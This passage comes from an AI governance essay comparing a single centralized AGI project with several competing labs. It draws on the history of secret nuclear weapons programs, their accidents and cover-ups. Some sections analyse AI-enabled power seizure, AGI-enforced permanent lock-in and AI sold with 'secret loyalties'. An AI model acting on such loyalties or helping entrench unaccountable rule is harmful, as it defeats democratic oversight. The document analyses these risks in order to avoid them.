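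Companies have also withheld some strong models from the public. Anthropic gave only a limited group access to Mythos 5, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September after finishing it. Competition does not always force a company to sell a finished model to everyone at once, which weakens Forethought's argument about commercial pressure, at least for models that are dangerous to sell.

Both companies had safety reasons for these limits, and neither case suggests that anyone planned to use the models to gain political power. Each company also had a strong competitor, so neither had the exclusive access a single project would have. But a safety policy that keeps dangerous models from criminals also keeps them from legislators and judges, unless the company makes exceptions.

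### How seized power could become permanent

Even very secure dictatorships have had trouble outlasting the dictator. Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos as his successor and made him swear to uphold the regime's principles. Franco died in 1975, and Spain held free elections less than two years later. Other regimes have ended in revolt, defeat in war or economic failure.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could remove most of these causes of change. They think an institution run by AGI could, with high probability, pursue almost any set of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They assume that developers have solved alignment.

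The institution would first have to preserve its goals. Later readers can reinterpret a written constitution, so a constitution alone is not enough. But a computer can store an entire AI mind that understands the founders' intentions. When a new question came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind and ask what it would decide. It could test each new AI official in the same way and reject any whose answers had drifted.

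Copying solves the problem of stored data decaying. Suppose each copy of a bit has an independent 1% chance of becoming wrong between checks. If the institution keeps nine copies, goes by the majority at each check, and then corrects the bad copies, it makes a mistake only when at least five are wrong at once, which happens about once in 80 million checks. More copies make errors rarer, and storing them far apart protects the data from fires and earthquakes.

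The institution would also have to carry out its decisions. It could use AI police and soldiers, which would not grow old, demand a share of power or sympathize with protesters, and the economy could run without the workers whose strikes have brought down earlier rulers. The remaining threat would be other countries. A regime that faced an equally powerful foreign state might still fall, but a decisive advantage over every other country would remove that threat.

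Finnveden and colleagues argue that such lasting rule is technically possible, but not that it is likely. The founders might quarrel before the system was complete, or decide to leave later generations free to change it. The same technology could also protect a constitution with free elections. A regime could ruin the lives of everyone born under it without lasting millions of years, but the longer it could last, the more it would matter who controlled the first system capable of enforcing it.

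### World government without a conquest

The first project to build AGI might come to govern the world without a coup. In *AGI and World Government* (Forethought research note, January 2026), MacAskill and Hadshar argue that this could happen "organically" if the intelligence explosion is large enough.

Rapid economic growth could give one country power over the others within a few years. Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output, and AI then doubles its economy every year while the rest of the world grows by 3% a year. After five years, the country would produce about 90% of the world's output. Other governments would depend on it for medicine, weapons and the AI that ran their own economies. It could set conditions for supplying them, and they would have little choice but to accept.

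Such growth would be far faster than any in history. The fastest-growing large economies have taken about seven years to double. Factories, mines and power plants also take time to build, even with unlimited intelligence. MacAskill and Hadshar also list less dramatic scenarios, including one where bottlenecks slow AI down and competitors soon catch up. If AI spread gradually, other countries could adopt it and keep much of their share of the world economy.

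Economic concentration could also undermine democracy within a country. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) considers an unlikely but severe outcome in which AGI radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. A government that no longer needed its citizens' labor or taxes would have less reason to listen to them, even if it had come to power legally.

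If the first AGI project were American and became a world government, about 96% of the world's people would have no vote in it, even if the project were perfectly democratic. Forethought sees the possibility of a world government as a further reason to prefer a coalition of democracies with temporary arrangements, as in MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI.

### Can a constitution limit superintelligence?

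Constitutions divide power, which is supposed to prevent coups and permanent rule by a few. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on constitutions for AGI, traces the idea to the Greek scholar Polybius, who admired the divided government of the Roman Republic in the second century BC. The essay argues that constitutions work by making power risky to abuse. For example, a president who ignores a court risks impeachment, resignations and losing the army's support.

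Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh question whether this can work for superintelligence in *Bounding Power ~ ∞* (2024), an essay that Katzke and Futerman use in their case against a race. Liberal democracy grew out of a republican tradition that succeeded in limiting despotic power. Superintelligence would give so much power that effective limits hardly seem credible. Without them, the best people could hope for might be "enlightened despotism", in which a ruler nobody can restrain happens to rule well.

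Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to build a superintelligence undermines the aim of protecting democracy from China, since the few people in command of it could also overpower their own country. A race would increase this danger because the project would have to work quickly and in secret, leaving the public and Congress little time to decide how to divide control.

For more than 60 years, American presidents have commanded enough nuclear weapons to destroy the country and none has become a dictator, but this is weak evidence that a constitution could restrain a president who controlled a superintelligence. Nuclear weapons are nearly useless for governing, whereas a superintelligence could help a president collect taxes, arrest a judge or find a whistleblower.

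A better reply is that limits on power depend on how it is distributed as well as how much of it there is. If Congress, the courts, the states and several companies each had an AI system of similar strength, each could resist the others, much as the branches of government do now. Deudney and Singh's argument is most convincing when one system is far stronger than all the others. A single project is an obvious way to create that situation, but a private company could also do so.

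### Private power and foreign dictatorship

The heads of AI companies have worried about private dictatorship for years. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, quotes a 2017 memo in which Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's founders, warned Elon Musk against a company structure that would let him "become a dictator" if he chose to. Aschenbrenner prefers a government project partly because voters cannot remove a company's chief executive and Congress cannot impeach one.

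One company could pull far ahead even if several are developing AGI. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its rival when its AI takes over research and makes progress ten times as fast. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made progress that would previously have taken 30 months. A lead that would matter little in an ordinary market could therefore become decisive, giving the company's owners the power that critics fear a single project would have.

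But a company would have to gain control of the army, the police and the right to tax, which a national project has on its side from the start. It could perhaps do so by selling the army AI with secret loyalties, but that is harder if the army also buys from its competitors. A government that notices the danger early can also still cut off the company's electricity. Centralizing would mean accepting a certain, large concentration of power to prevent one that might never occur. Centralizing makes more sense if one company is already far ahead and regulation cannot narrow the gap.

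Having several companies does not reliably restrain a government either. Anthropic lost federal business because it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and OpenAI then took that business. OpenAI said it shared some of Anthropic's principles, but its work is classified, so the public cannot independently check whether its safeguards work. As the Toda Peace Institute's *When the guardrails come off* puts it, "What changed was not the principle but the company." Competition gave the government another supplier when the first one refused. But Anthropic's independence also allowed it to make the dispute public and take it to court.

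Supporters of a national project also argue that Americans might avoid domestic tyranny only to live under a foreign one, since American checks and balances might not matter much if China gained a decisive advantage first. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) replies that the United States can beat China at the frontier but not at centralization, which an authoritarian system can pursue without political consequences at home. That is a good reason to doubt that copying China would help, but it does not answer the argument that merging the American labs would determine whether the United States wins or loses.

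Whether a single American project lowers the total risk of dictatorship depends on how much it reduces China's chance of winning and how much it raises the danger at home. As an invented example, suppose that with several American companies, China has a 20% chance of winning, and an American victory has a 5% chance of ending in a domestic dictatorship. Counting a Chinese victory as dictatorship too, the total chance is 20% + (80% × 5%), or 24%. If a single project halves China's chance to 10% but triples the domestic danger to 15%, the total is 10% + (90% × 15%), or 23.5%, almost the same. If China centralizes too and its chance stays at 20%, the total with a single American project rises to 32%.

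The case for accepting more danger at home therefore depends on the project greatly improving the odds of beating China, which Forethought doubts. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, rejects the idea that the only options are a race or a foreign victory. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the nonprofit wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by making AI labs more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. Such a delay would leave more time to build institutions that could limit superintelligence, but it would be unlikely to last until 2040 unless China slowed down too.

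## How safe were secret state weapons programs?

Supporters of a single AGI project expect a government without domestic competitors to take more care than companies in a race. Governments have already run dangerous technologies as secret monopolies, and their safety records vary widely. The American, Soviet and British weapons programs contaminated rivers, farms and towns, and officials often didn't tell the people who lived there. Yet no nuclear weapon has ever produced a nuclear explosion by accident, and the US Navy has operated reactors since the 1950s without a reactor accident. The difference depended largely on whether anyone could overrule the people responsible for production.

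### Two calculations about fusion

In 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb asked whether it might set the atmosphere on fire. If the explosion fused nitrogen nuclei, and the heat from this fused more nitrogen in the surrounding air, the reaction could spread around the planet. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, thought it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

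The fire can spread only if fusing nuclei add energy to the hot air faster than its electrons lose energy as radiation, which mostly escapes. Nobody had measured how easily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. Edward Teller and two colleagues wrote up the calculation in August 1946, a year after the first test, and found that the losses were larger than the gains at every temperature. The gap was smallest at around 100 billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains, and no bomb then planned could heat enough air to that temperature.

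Manhattan Project physicists concluded that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but admitted that their argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory published a fuller analysis that ruled out igniting the air or the oceans under any circumstances.

The weapons physicists made a serious mistake in a different fusion calculation. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, would contribute very little. In *The precipice*, Toby Ord compares this calculation with the correct one about whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Getting one of the two wrong is a reason to distrust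 a very small probability that rests on a single secret calculation, though it does not mean that the atmosphere had an even chance of catching fire.

Commanders went ahead with the Bravo test although the wind forecast had worsened overnight. Fallout reached inhabited atolls, and the military moved 236 islanders away two to three days later, after many had begun to feel sick. The fallout also hit 23 Japanese fishermen, one of whom died that September. Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues (2007), in *The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing*, screened 3,709 Marshallese born before the test and diagnosed 30 thyroid cancers, though some of these cancers would have occurred anyway. A National Cancer Institute team estimated in 2010 that all the American tests in the islands would eventually cause about 170 cancers.

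### Deadlines

The Manhattan Project detonated the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test in New Mexico on July 16, 1945, the day before President Truman's conference with Stalin and Churchill opened at Potsdam. Weeks earlier, two of the project's scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, had warned that radioactive dust might fall on nearby towns and force people to leave. They estimated that someone in the area could receive 22 roentgens of radiation within hours, when the safety limit was 0.1 roentgens a day.

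The project's head, General Groves, was more concerned about secrecy and lawsuits. According to the National Security Archive (2024), when a project doctor, James Nolan, brought him a safety plan, Groves asked whether he was "a Hearst propagandist", a reference to a publisher of sensational newspapers. A more senior doctor had to persuade Groves to approve the plan. Soldiers then waited near the site with tents and food for 450 people, and officials prepared a press release blaming gas shells in an exploded ammunition dump. Officials planned to evacuate people only if their exposure reached 60 to 100 roentgens, at least 600 times the daily limit.

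Manhattan Project officials never ordered an evacuation for the Trinity test. They also didn't warn residents beforehand or tell them about the health hazards afterwards, according to a passage quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Planners had overlooked a ranching family, the Ratliffs, who received an estimated 47 roentgens in two weeks. The two-week limit was 1.4. Project doctors visited the family several times but apparently never mentioned the risk. One of the doctors, Louis Hempelmann, later said of the people who were probably overexposed that "they couldn't prove it and we couldn't prove it".

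Researchers can no longer trace everyone who lived near the Trinity test and count the illnesses, so they estimate the harm from reconstructed radiation doses and cancer rates among Japanese survivors of the atomic bombings. *Projected Cancer Risks to Residents of New Mexico from Exposure to Trinity* (Cahoon, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) estimates 80 to 530 extra thyroid cancers and 210 to 460 other extra solid cancers among the state's 581,489 residents at the time. These totals are small compared with the 183,000 other solid cancers expected without fallout, but in the five counties with the most fallout, the test may account for 17% to 58% of thyroid cancers.

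The fallout also spread far beyond New Mexico. It reached 46 states within ten days, according to *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests* (Philippe, Alzner and colleagues, 2026), which used historical weather data. Congress passed a law in 1990 to compensate people exposed to fallout, but didn't include New Mexico's residents until 2025.

Hanford, the plant in Washington state that made the plutonium for the Trinity bomb, shows the effect of a deadline most clearly. When workers dissolved used reactor fuel to extract plutonium, radioactive iodine escaped through the chimneys. The plant released nearly 685,000 curies of it between 1944 and 1947, according to the *ACHRE Report* by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, from an inquiry that President Clinton ordered in 1994. (A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second.) In 1947 a new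 civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), took over the weapons program. Its safety advisers decided that wartime levels of risk were no longer appropriate, and by 1949 daily releases had fallen by a factor of 1,000, largely because Hanford let the fuel cool for longer and put filters or scrubbers in the exhaust. Knowledge of the hazard had also improved, but longer cooling was not a new idea, and Hanford had not done it earlier mainly because it would have slowed bomb production.

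The Soviet Union was in even more of a hurry to build its first bomb. From 1949, the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals poured radioactive waste into the Techa River, where villagers got their drinking water. The plant's managers knew what the waste contained, but they diverted most of it to a lake only after surveys in 1951 showed how badly it had contaminated the river. Officials moved about 7,500 people away over the following years. Lyudmila Krestinina and colleagues (2005) followed 29,873 people who had lived along the river and estimated that radiation caused about 2.5% of the group's deaths from solid cancers and 63% of its deaths from leukemia.

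Britain's worst reactor accident followed a similar rush. In 1957 the government wanted a hydrogen bomb before an international test ban could stop it, and the reactors at Windscale, on the coast of northwest England, had to supply material for it. *Windscale 1957* (1992), by the official historian Lorna Arnold, describes how managers put new and less robust cartridges into reactors designed for another purpose. On October 8, operators heated one reactor to release energy that had built up in its graphite, a routine procedure for which they had no proper manual. Their thermometers were not in the hottest parts of the reactor, and two days later they found it on fire.

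Workers put the fire out with water, at some risk of an explosion. Filters at the top of the chimney caught part of the radioactivity. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on them after construction began, and colleagues had mocked them as "Cockcroft's Follies". The authorities poured away milk from farms across about 500 square kilometers, which protected local children. Roger Clarke of Britain's National Radiological Protection Board estimated in 1990 that the fire would eventually cause around 100 fatal cancers.

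### What neighbors and workers did not know

At Mayak and Hanford, officials usually knew more about the danger than the people exposed to it. In 1946, Hanford officials wanted to measure radioactive iodine in farm animals without alarming the owners. Security agents took one of the site's biologists around nearby farms under a false name and introduced him as a livestock specialist from the Department of Agriculture. He held his instrument against the animals' thyroids when the farmers weren't looking. During the war, Groves had refused to allow a practice evacuation at Hanford because he thought it would ruin the project's security.

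On December 3, 1949, the Hanford plutonium plant deliberately released radioactive iodine in an experiment called the "Green Run". The Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, and the US Air Force wanted to practice detecting plutonium plants from their exhaust. Workers processed fuel after 16 days of cooling instead of the usual 90 to 100, and did not run the scrubbers. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so a quarter remains after 16 days, but only about one part in 2,400 after 90.

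About 8,000 curies escaped. The weather was worse than planned, and radioactivity on vegetation reached up to 400 times the level then considered safe for livestock over the long term. Nobody at Hanford knew that children near such facilities received most of their dose from milk. Jack Healy, who approved the release that night, later suggested that the plant's manager would have objected strongly if he had known about the milk.

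It is harder to say whom the iodine harmed. The Hanford Thyroid Disease Study, published in 2004, examined 3,440 people who had lived near the plant as children and found no link between their estimated doses and thyroid disease. The doses were uncertain, so the researchers could not rule out a small effect.

Information about hazards was often military information too. In 1954, Hanford's manager warned that parts of the Columbia River might have to be closed to fishing. A foreign analyst could have used contamination data to estimate the plant's plutonium output, and officials also feared the publicity. For many years they published neither the figures nor a warning about the fish.

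Soviet secrecy was stricter. On September 29, 1957, a tank of nuclear waste at Mayak exploded after its cooling system failed. The accident is named after Kyshtym, the nearest town on public maps. According to Soviet figures released in 1989, about 2 million curies spread beyond the plant, over an area where about 270,000 people lived. Officials moved about 1,100 people within ten days, but took roughly eight months or longer to move another 10,000 or so. Villagers had to abandon their homes and animals without learning why.

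Foreign intelligence agencies did not reliably disclose the accidents they learned about. The CIA had heard about a disaster at Mayak by about 1960, but the public learned of it in 1976 from Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist.

In September 1957, plutonium scraps caught fire at Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that shaped plutonium into bomb parts. The fire reached the flammable exhaust filters and carried plutonium out of the building. In May 1969, a second fire spread through workstations that still contained large amounts of flammable plastic and shielding, and nearly burned through the roof. Firefighters eventually used water on both fires, although it can help plutonium start a chain reaction.

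The second fire led outside scientists to sample soil beyond the fence, and in 1970 they found plutonium in it. Much of it had come from leaking waste drums, a separate problem that the neighbors had not known about either. A Colorado health department study in the 1990s estimated that all these releases raised neighbors' cancer risk only slightly. The near-failure of the roof in 1969 is more worrying than the harm that occurred, because the plant was upwind of a large city.

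### Secrecy to avoid blame

Officials also kept secrets that would have been of little use to an enemy. One was that between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to find out how quickly the body gets rid of it. The results helped set safety limits for workers, but nobody expected the patients to benefit. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that the patients had probably not given informed consent. Doctors chose some of them because they were already dying, but others had been misdiagnosed, and a few lived for more than 20 years. The committee could not determine whether the plutonium had physically harmed anyone.

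The new AEC learned of the injections around the time it took over in 1947. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that an AEC official had argued against publishing a report about them because it could lead to a "devastating lawsuit". *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (Deseret News, 1994) quotes a 1947 memo that ordered secrecy for papers on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

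The AEC also wrote rules requiring informed consent and a possible benefit to the patient. It then used these rules to decide which old experiments it could reveal, so the least ethical ones stayed secret. When government researchers examined surviving patients in 1973, they hid the purpose of the exams. The House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power's *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs* (1986) described the injections, but the injections did not become a national scandal until a newspaper identified some of the patients in 1993.

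The deadliest case of this kind occurred on April 2, 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet biological weapons program, in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, so admitting the cause would have meant admitting a violation, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Local doctors did not recognize the disease until an autopsy more than a week later, and the KGB confiscated hospital records.

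*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), by Matthew Meselson and colleagues, traced the outbreak to spores released from the laboratory. The researchers identified 77 victims, 66 of whom had died, and plotted where each had been in early April. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, and animals had died in villages further along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction on April 2. Contaminated meat could not explain this pattern. They estimated the release at less than a gram of spores.

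| Event | Official account at the time | When the public learned more | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium injections, 1945–47 | None | 1970s | About 30 years |
| Green Run, 1949 | None | 1986 | 37 years |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | A "routine" test; those exposed were well | When the fishing boat reached Japan | About 2 weeks |
| Kyshtym explosion, 1957 | None; a local newspaper described northern lights | 1976, from an exile; 1989, officially | 19 or 32 years |
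| Rocky Flats fire, 1957 | No significant contamination | 1970 | 13 years |
| Windscale fire, 1957 | A shortened report | 1988 | 30 years |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax, 1979 | Contaminated meat | 1992 | 13 years |

The truth about Bravo came out quickly because some of the victims sailed home to Japan, where the United States could not suppress the news. The British public learned about the Windscale fire and the contaminated milk within days. But Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full inquiry report, which criticized the reactor's management, because he feared that publishing it would lead the United States to refuse to share nuclear secrets with Britain.

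The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments accepted that governments may need to hide weapon designs and intelligence methods. But it found that officials had also used secrecy to protect themselves from embarrassment and lawsuits, while saying in public that only national security could justify secrecy. Mark Goodman, who studied the deliberate releases, notes that the Green Run's intelligence purpose stayed secret until 1993, seven years after the release became known. According to AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995), the committee thought the secrecy and later dishonesty had probably done more damage than the radiation. That judgment concerns the American experiments and releases, and it would be hard to defend for the Techa River or Sverdlovsk.

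### Learning from accidents

A secret program can still learn from its accidents, especially when they kill its own experts. On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, was stacking metal bricks around a ball of plutonium. The bricks reflected neutrons back into it, bringing it closer to a chain reaction. He dropped one onto the pile, the reaction began, and he died 25 days later, according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014).

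Nine months after Daghlian's accident, his colleague Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold a reflector slightly away from the same ball of plutonium. The screwdriver slipped, and Slotin died nine days later. According to the Nuclear Museum, Los Alamos then stopped its work on chain reactions and resumed it only after moving people to a distant control room. Daghlian's death had been warning enough, but the laboratory had let the experiments continue by hand. The Linda Hall Library says secrecy kept what happened to Daghlian from the public for a long time.

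Soviet scientists made a similar mistake 22 years later. In April 1968, two experienced specialists at a weapons laboratory in the Urals stayed late to finish an experiment. They were hurrying, with theater tickets for that evening but no government deadline. They had left the sensitive warning instrument switched off, and nobody was in the control room, although the rules required someone to be there. As one man lowered a heavy uranium reflector, the other guided it into place by hand. A chain reaction began, and both men died within two months.

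The last American accident of this kind was in 1978. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) credits the improvement to changes including common safety standards, better hazard analysis, sturdier designs, stronger oversight and shared lessons between sites. Sharing lessons is difficult in a program that keeps its sites from knowing about each other's work.

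### Rickover's navy

The US naval reactor program has the best safety record. Admiral Hyman Rickover led it from the late 1940s until 1982, and its first submarine, *Nautilus*, went to sea under nuclear power in 1955. By the program's own count, its ships have operated reactors for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its designs were secret and it too was under Cold War pressure, so secrecy and urgency do not always lead to a bad safety record.

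Rickover held positions in both the Navy and the AEC, so neither could easily overrule him. In *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990), the official historian Francis Duncan describes how Rickover used that independence. He interviewed officers himself before accepting them, and they trained on working reactors on land before going to sea. His representatives at shipyards and laboratories reported directly to him, and ships had to report even small faults. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 recommended Rickover's program to NASA as an example of how to keep technical decisions independent of schedules and budgets.

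Design rules mattered as well. Rickover's reactors had to stay shut down even if one control rod was stuck all the way out. SL-1, a small US Army reactor in Idaho, did not meet this standard. In January 1961, someone lifted its central rod too far by hand during maintenance, and the resulting explosion killed all three men present.

The Soviet navy used similar technology with much worse results. A reactor leak on the submarine K-19 in July 1961 killed eight men within weeks, and an explosion during refueling near Vladivostok killed ten in 1985. Soviet shipyards had worked under intense pressure to catch up with the Americans, and no Soviet official had both Rickover's technical control and his independence.

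The one important qualification to the American record is the loss of the submarine *Thresher*, which sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a burst pipe had probably caused flooding, but the reactor had also shut down, and the crew could not restart it quickly enough to drive the ship to the surface. The shutdown worked as designed to protect the reactor, but the crew needed power more than that protection. Rickover's program later shortened the restart procedure.

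### Bombs that did not explode

The Pentagon officially lists 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. Aircraft crashed or burned with bombs on board, and in several cases the bombs' conventional explosives went off. At Palomares in Spain in 1966 and Thule in Greenland in 1968, the explosions scattered plutonium over the surrounding area. None of the accidents caused a nuclear explosion.

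Luck played some part in the safety record of secret state weapons programs. When a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961, one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of the steps needed to arm it. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a disaster.

In 1968 the government required the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a fire or a crash. Under a separate rule, the chance of a significant nuclear yield had to be below one in a million if the explosives that squeeze a weapon's core went off at any single point.

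Sandia's engineers met the limits by designing weapons to fail safely. A "strong link" is a switch that closes only when it receives a long, specific pattern of signals, which a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. A "weak link" is a part the weapon needs to detonate. It breaks at a lower temperature than the strong link, so a fire disables the weapon before the strong link can fail. Later weapons also used explosives that are very hard to set off by accident. Permissive action links, the coded locks that President Kennedy ordered for weapons in Europe in 1962, mainly guard against unauthorized use rather than accidents.

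The accident record alone cannot confirm that the weapons met the limits. If each of the 32 accidents had carried a 9% chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing none. The evidence is even weaker because some of the weapons had no nuclear core installed. To be confident in a figure of one in a million, engineers have to understand how each part fails, which they can test with fires, impacts and electrical faults.

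Sandia was separate from the armed forces, which mostly wanted weapons certain to work when needed. But its engineers could only advise. In 1974 they urged the government to modify or retire older weapons that lacked the new protections. The Air Force kept bombers on alert with some of those weapons until 1990.

### The breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission

The AEC both made nuclear weapons and judged whether making them was safe. It had some success doing both, such as when it cut Hanford's emissions. But when safety conflicted with production or reputation, the same commissioners had to choose between them, and few outsiders knew enough to object. Early classification rules required officials to protect the government's "prestige", according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Openness*.

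In 1954 Congress gave the AEC a second conflict of this kind by making it both promote and regulate civilian nuclear power. By the early 1970s, critics in Congress and some of the AEC's own scientists were complaining that it had played down doubts about whether emergency cooling systems would work. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. An independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and inspecting civilian reactors, while research and weapons production went to another agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

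The new regulator had no authority over most of the weapons plants, so the department that produced the bombs continued to regulate itself. Britain had made a similar exception in 1959, when Parliament created a nuclear inspectorate after the Windscale fire but exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale.

Congress created an independent safety board for American nuclear weapons plants in 1988. Its members could inspect sites and publish recommendations, but could not order a plant to close. In June 1989, agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, a plant owned by another federal agency, to investigate environmental crimes. Plutonium production there stopped later that year and never resumed. The company that ran the plant later pleaded guilty and paid an $18.5 million fine.

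A program can be safe without separating promotion from regulation. Rickover was responsible for both building naval reactors and keeping them safe, and his system worked partly because he cared intensely about technical discipline and stayed in charge for more than 30 years. Congress could not count on finding someone like him to run every weapons plant, and an official with his independence who cared less about safety would have been very hard to stop.

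## How much do weapons programs tell us about an AGI project?

The accidents at Hanford, Mayak and Windscale show that a government with a monopoly on a dangerous technology can be careless with it, but not that governments usually are or that private companies would have done better. This evidence and its limits both matter for the choice between one AGI project and several.

### A poor sample

These cases are well known because things went wrong. Plants that run for decades without trouble don't prompt inquiries, so the sample overrepresents failures. Secrecy may have the opposite effect, since some accidents could still be hidden. Surviving records also need checking. The National Academies' *Evaluation of Manhattan Project Records for Veteran Health and Exposure Assessments* (2025), for example, examines how complete the project's exposure records are.

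Weapons work is also dangerous however a country organizes it, because plutonium can start a chain reaction in a private plant as well as a state one. To find out how much danger secret state control added, a researcher would have to compare secret state programs with private or open work that had similar hazards, ideally in the same country and decade.

Private industry has had terrible accidents too. In December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, majority-owned by the American company Union Carbide, leaked a toxic gas that killed thousands of people, far more than any single accident in the weapons programs. The managers had turned off a refrigeration unit that was supposed to keep the chemical cool. Companies have also hidden hazards without any military reason for secrecy. In the 1920s, the US Radium Corporation kept Harvard investigators from publishing their finding that radium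 paint was harming its workers, and told state officials that the workers were healthy.

Civil nuclear power is the closest comparison, but it supports no simple conclusion. A privately owned reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, while the secretive US naval program reports no reactor accidents, though its reactors are smaller and easier to cool. The worst civil accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, happened in a state-run industry that had not told its operators about a dangerous design flaw. Whether a reactor was Soviet or American seems to have mattered at least as much for safety as whether it was military or civilian.

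A systematic comparison would count accidents per reactor-year, or per ton of dangerous material, under different kinds of management. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and describes none that makes such a comparison.

### Where the Manhattan Project was careful

The nearest thing to such a comparison comes from the Manhattan Project's own official history. In it, the Manhattan District (1945), the army organization that ran the project, reports injury rates 62% below those of comparable private industry. Its staff and contractors worked about 848 million hours in 30 months. In that time, 62 people died and 3,879 had disabling injuries, according to the Nuclear Museum. That is roughly 15 deaths a year per 100,000 full-time workers. The District estimated that its safety program saved 94 lives and cost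 $2.8 million, or about a dollar per employee per month.

The District was assessing its own safety record, and its figures leave out Los Alamos. They also count only injuries that stopped people from working at the time, so they miss cancers that appeared decades later. Still, the safety program looks serious. Large contractors had to hire full-time safety engineers, and a board investigated every fatal accident. The District conceded that secrecy had weakened the normal pressures to prevent accidents, but thought the program had made up for this.

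Wellerstein (2015) writes in *How to die at Los Alamos* that one reason for the effort to prevent accidents was that injuries meant lost working time, so every accident delayed the bomb. Hazards that took years to hurt anyone did not delay it. In a comment on the article, Emily Strasser quotes a July 1945 project memo about moving workers away from harmful exposures. Officials feared that moving them would make other workers suspicious, and that people who knew their health might be permanently damaged would lose their "spirit and willingness".

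The project was therefore most careful about accidents that would quickly slow its own work, and less careful about harm that came later or fell on outsiders. An AGI project might similarly be quick to fix a model that crashed or deleted files, but it would have less reason to spend months looking for a hidden disposition that had not yet caused trouble.

### Gibbons and the limits of the analogy

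Even a perfect history of weapons programs would be of little use if AI were too different from weapons. The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons wrote in September 2026 that the comparison with nuclear weapons had prevailed over dozens of others and was misdirecting AI policy. Gibbons thinks analysts have neglected three parts of the comparison: who is in command, how safety works, and what the name "Manhattan Project" implies.

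She finds the comparison with nuclear command partly useful because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed that a president should need someone else's agreement to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear-armed countries already involve more than one person. But nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. A president's order could kill millions within half an hour, whereas a company's decision to release a model does its damage later, when other people misuse it.

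Her objection applies best to companies that sell their models. A centralized project that kept its strongest model for a few officials would be more like a weapons program in this respect. Another common objection is that companies build AI while states built the bomb, but a national project would remove that difference. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that the lack of state involvement in AI is unusual for a technology of such strategic importance.

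| | Secret weapons programs | AI companies in 2026 | A centralized AGI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of deadlines | War or a foreign rival | Domestic and foreign competitors | Mainly a foreign rival |
| Secrecy | Very high | Partial | Probably very high |
| Who judges safety | Mostly the program | Mostly the company, with some outside testing | The project, unless someone can overrule it |
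| Where dissenters can go | Out of the field, often in silence | To a competitor or the press | Out of the field, perhaps in silence |
| Design goal | Known in advance | Partly unknown | Partly unknown |
| Can the product act by itself? | No | Increasingly | Yes |
| Uses | Military | General | General, perhaps for a few users |

A centralized project resembles the weapons programs in its organization (the first four rows). The most important similarity is the deadlines, because supporters of a single project expect it to be less rushed. No American, Soviet or British company was competing to build the bomb, but all three governments hurried because of other countries.

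An AGI project would probably also be secret. The Federation of American Scientists calls secrecy the overriding factor of the Manhattan Project, one that affected everything else. But secrecy did not keep rivals far behind. Hatz reports that Toby Ord concluded from the Soviet spying that developers should not leave safety work until just before they build powerful AI, since even security like that at Los Alamos would leave them little time for it.

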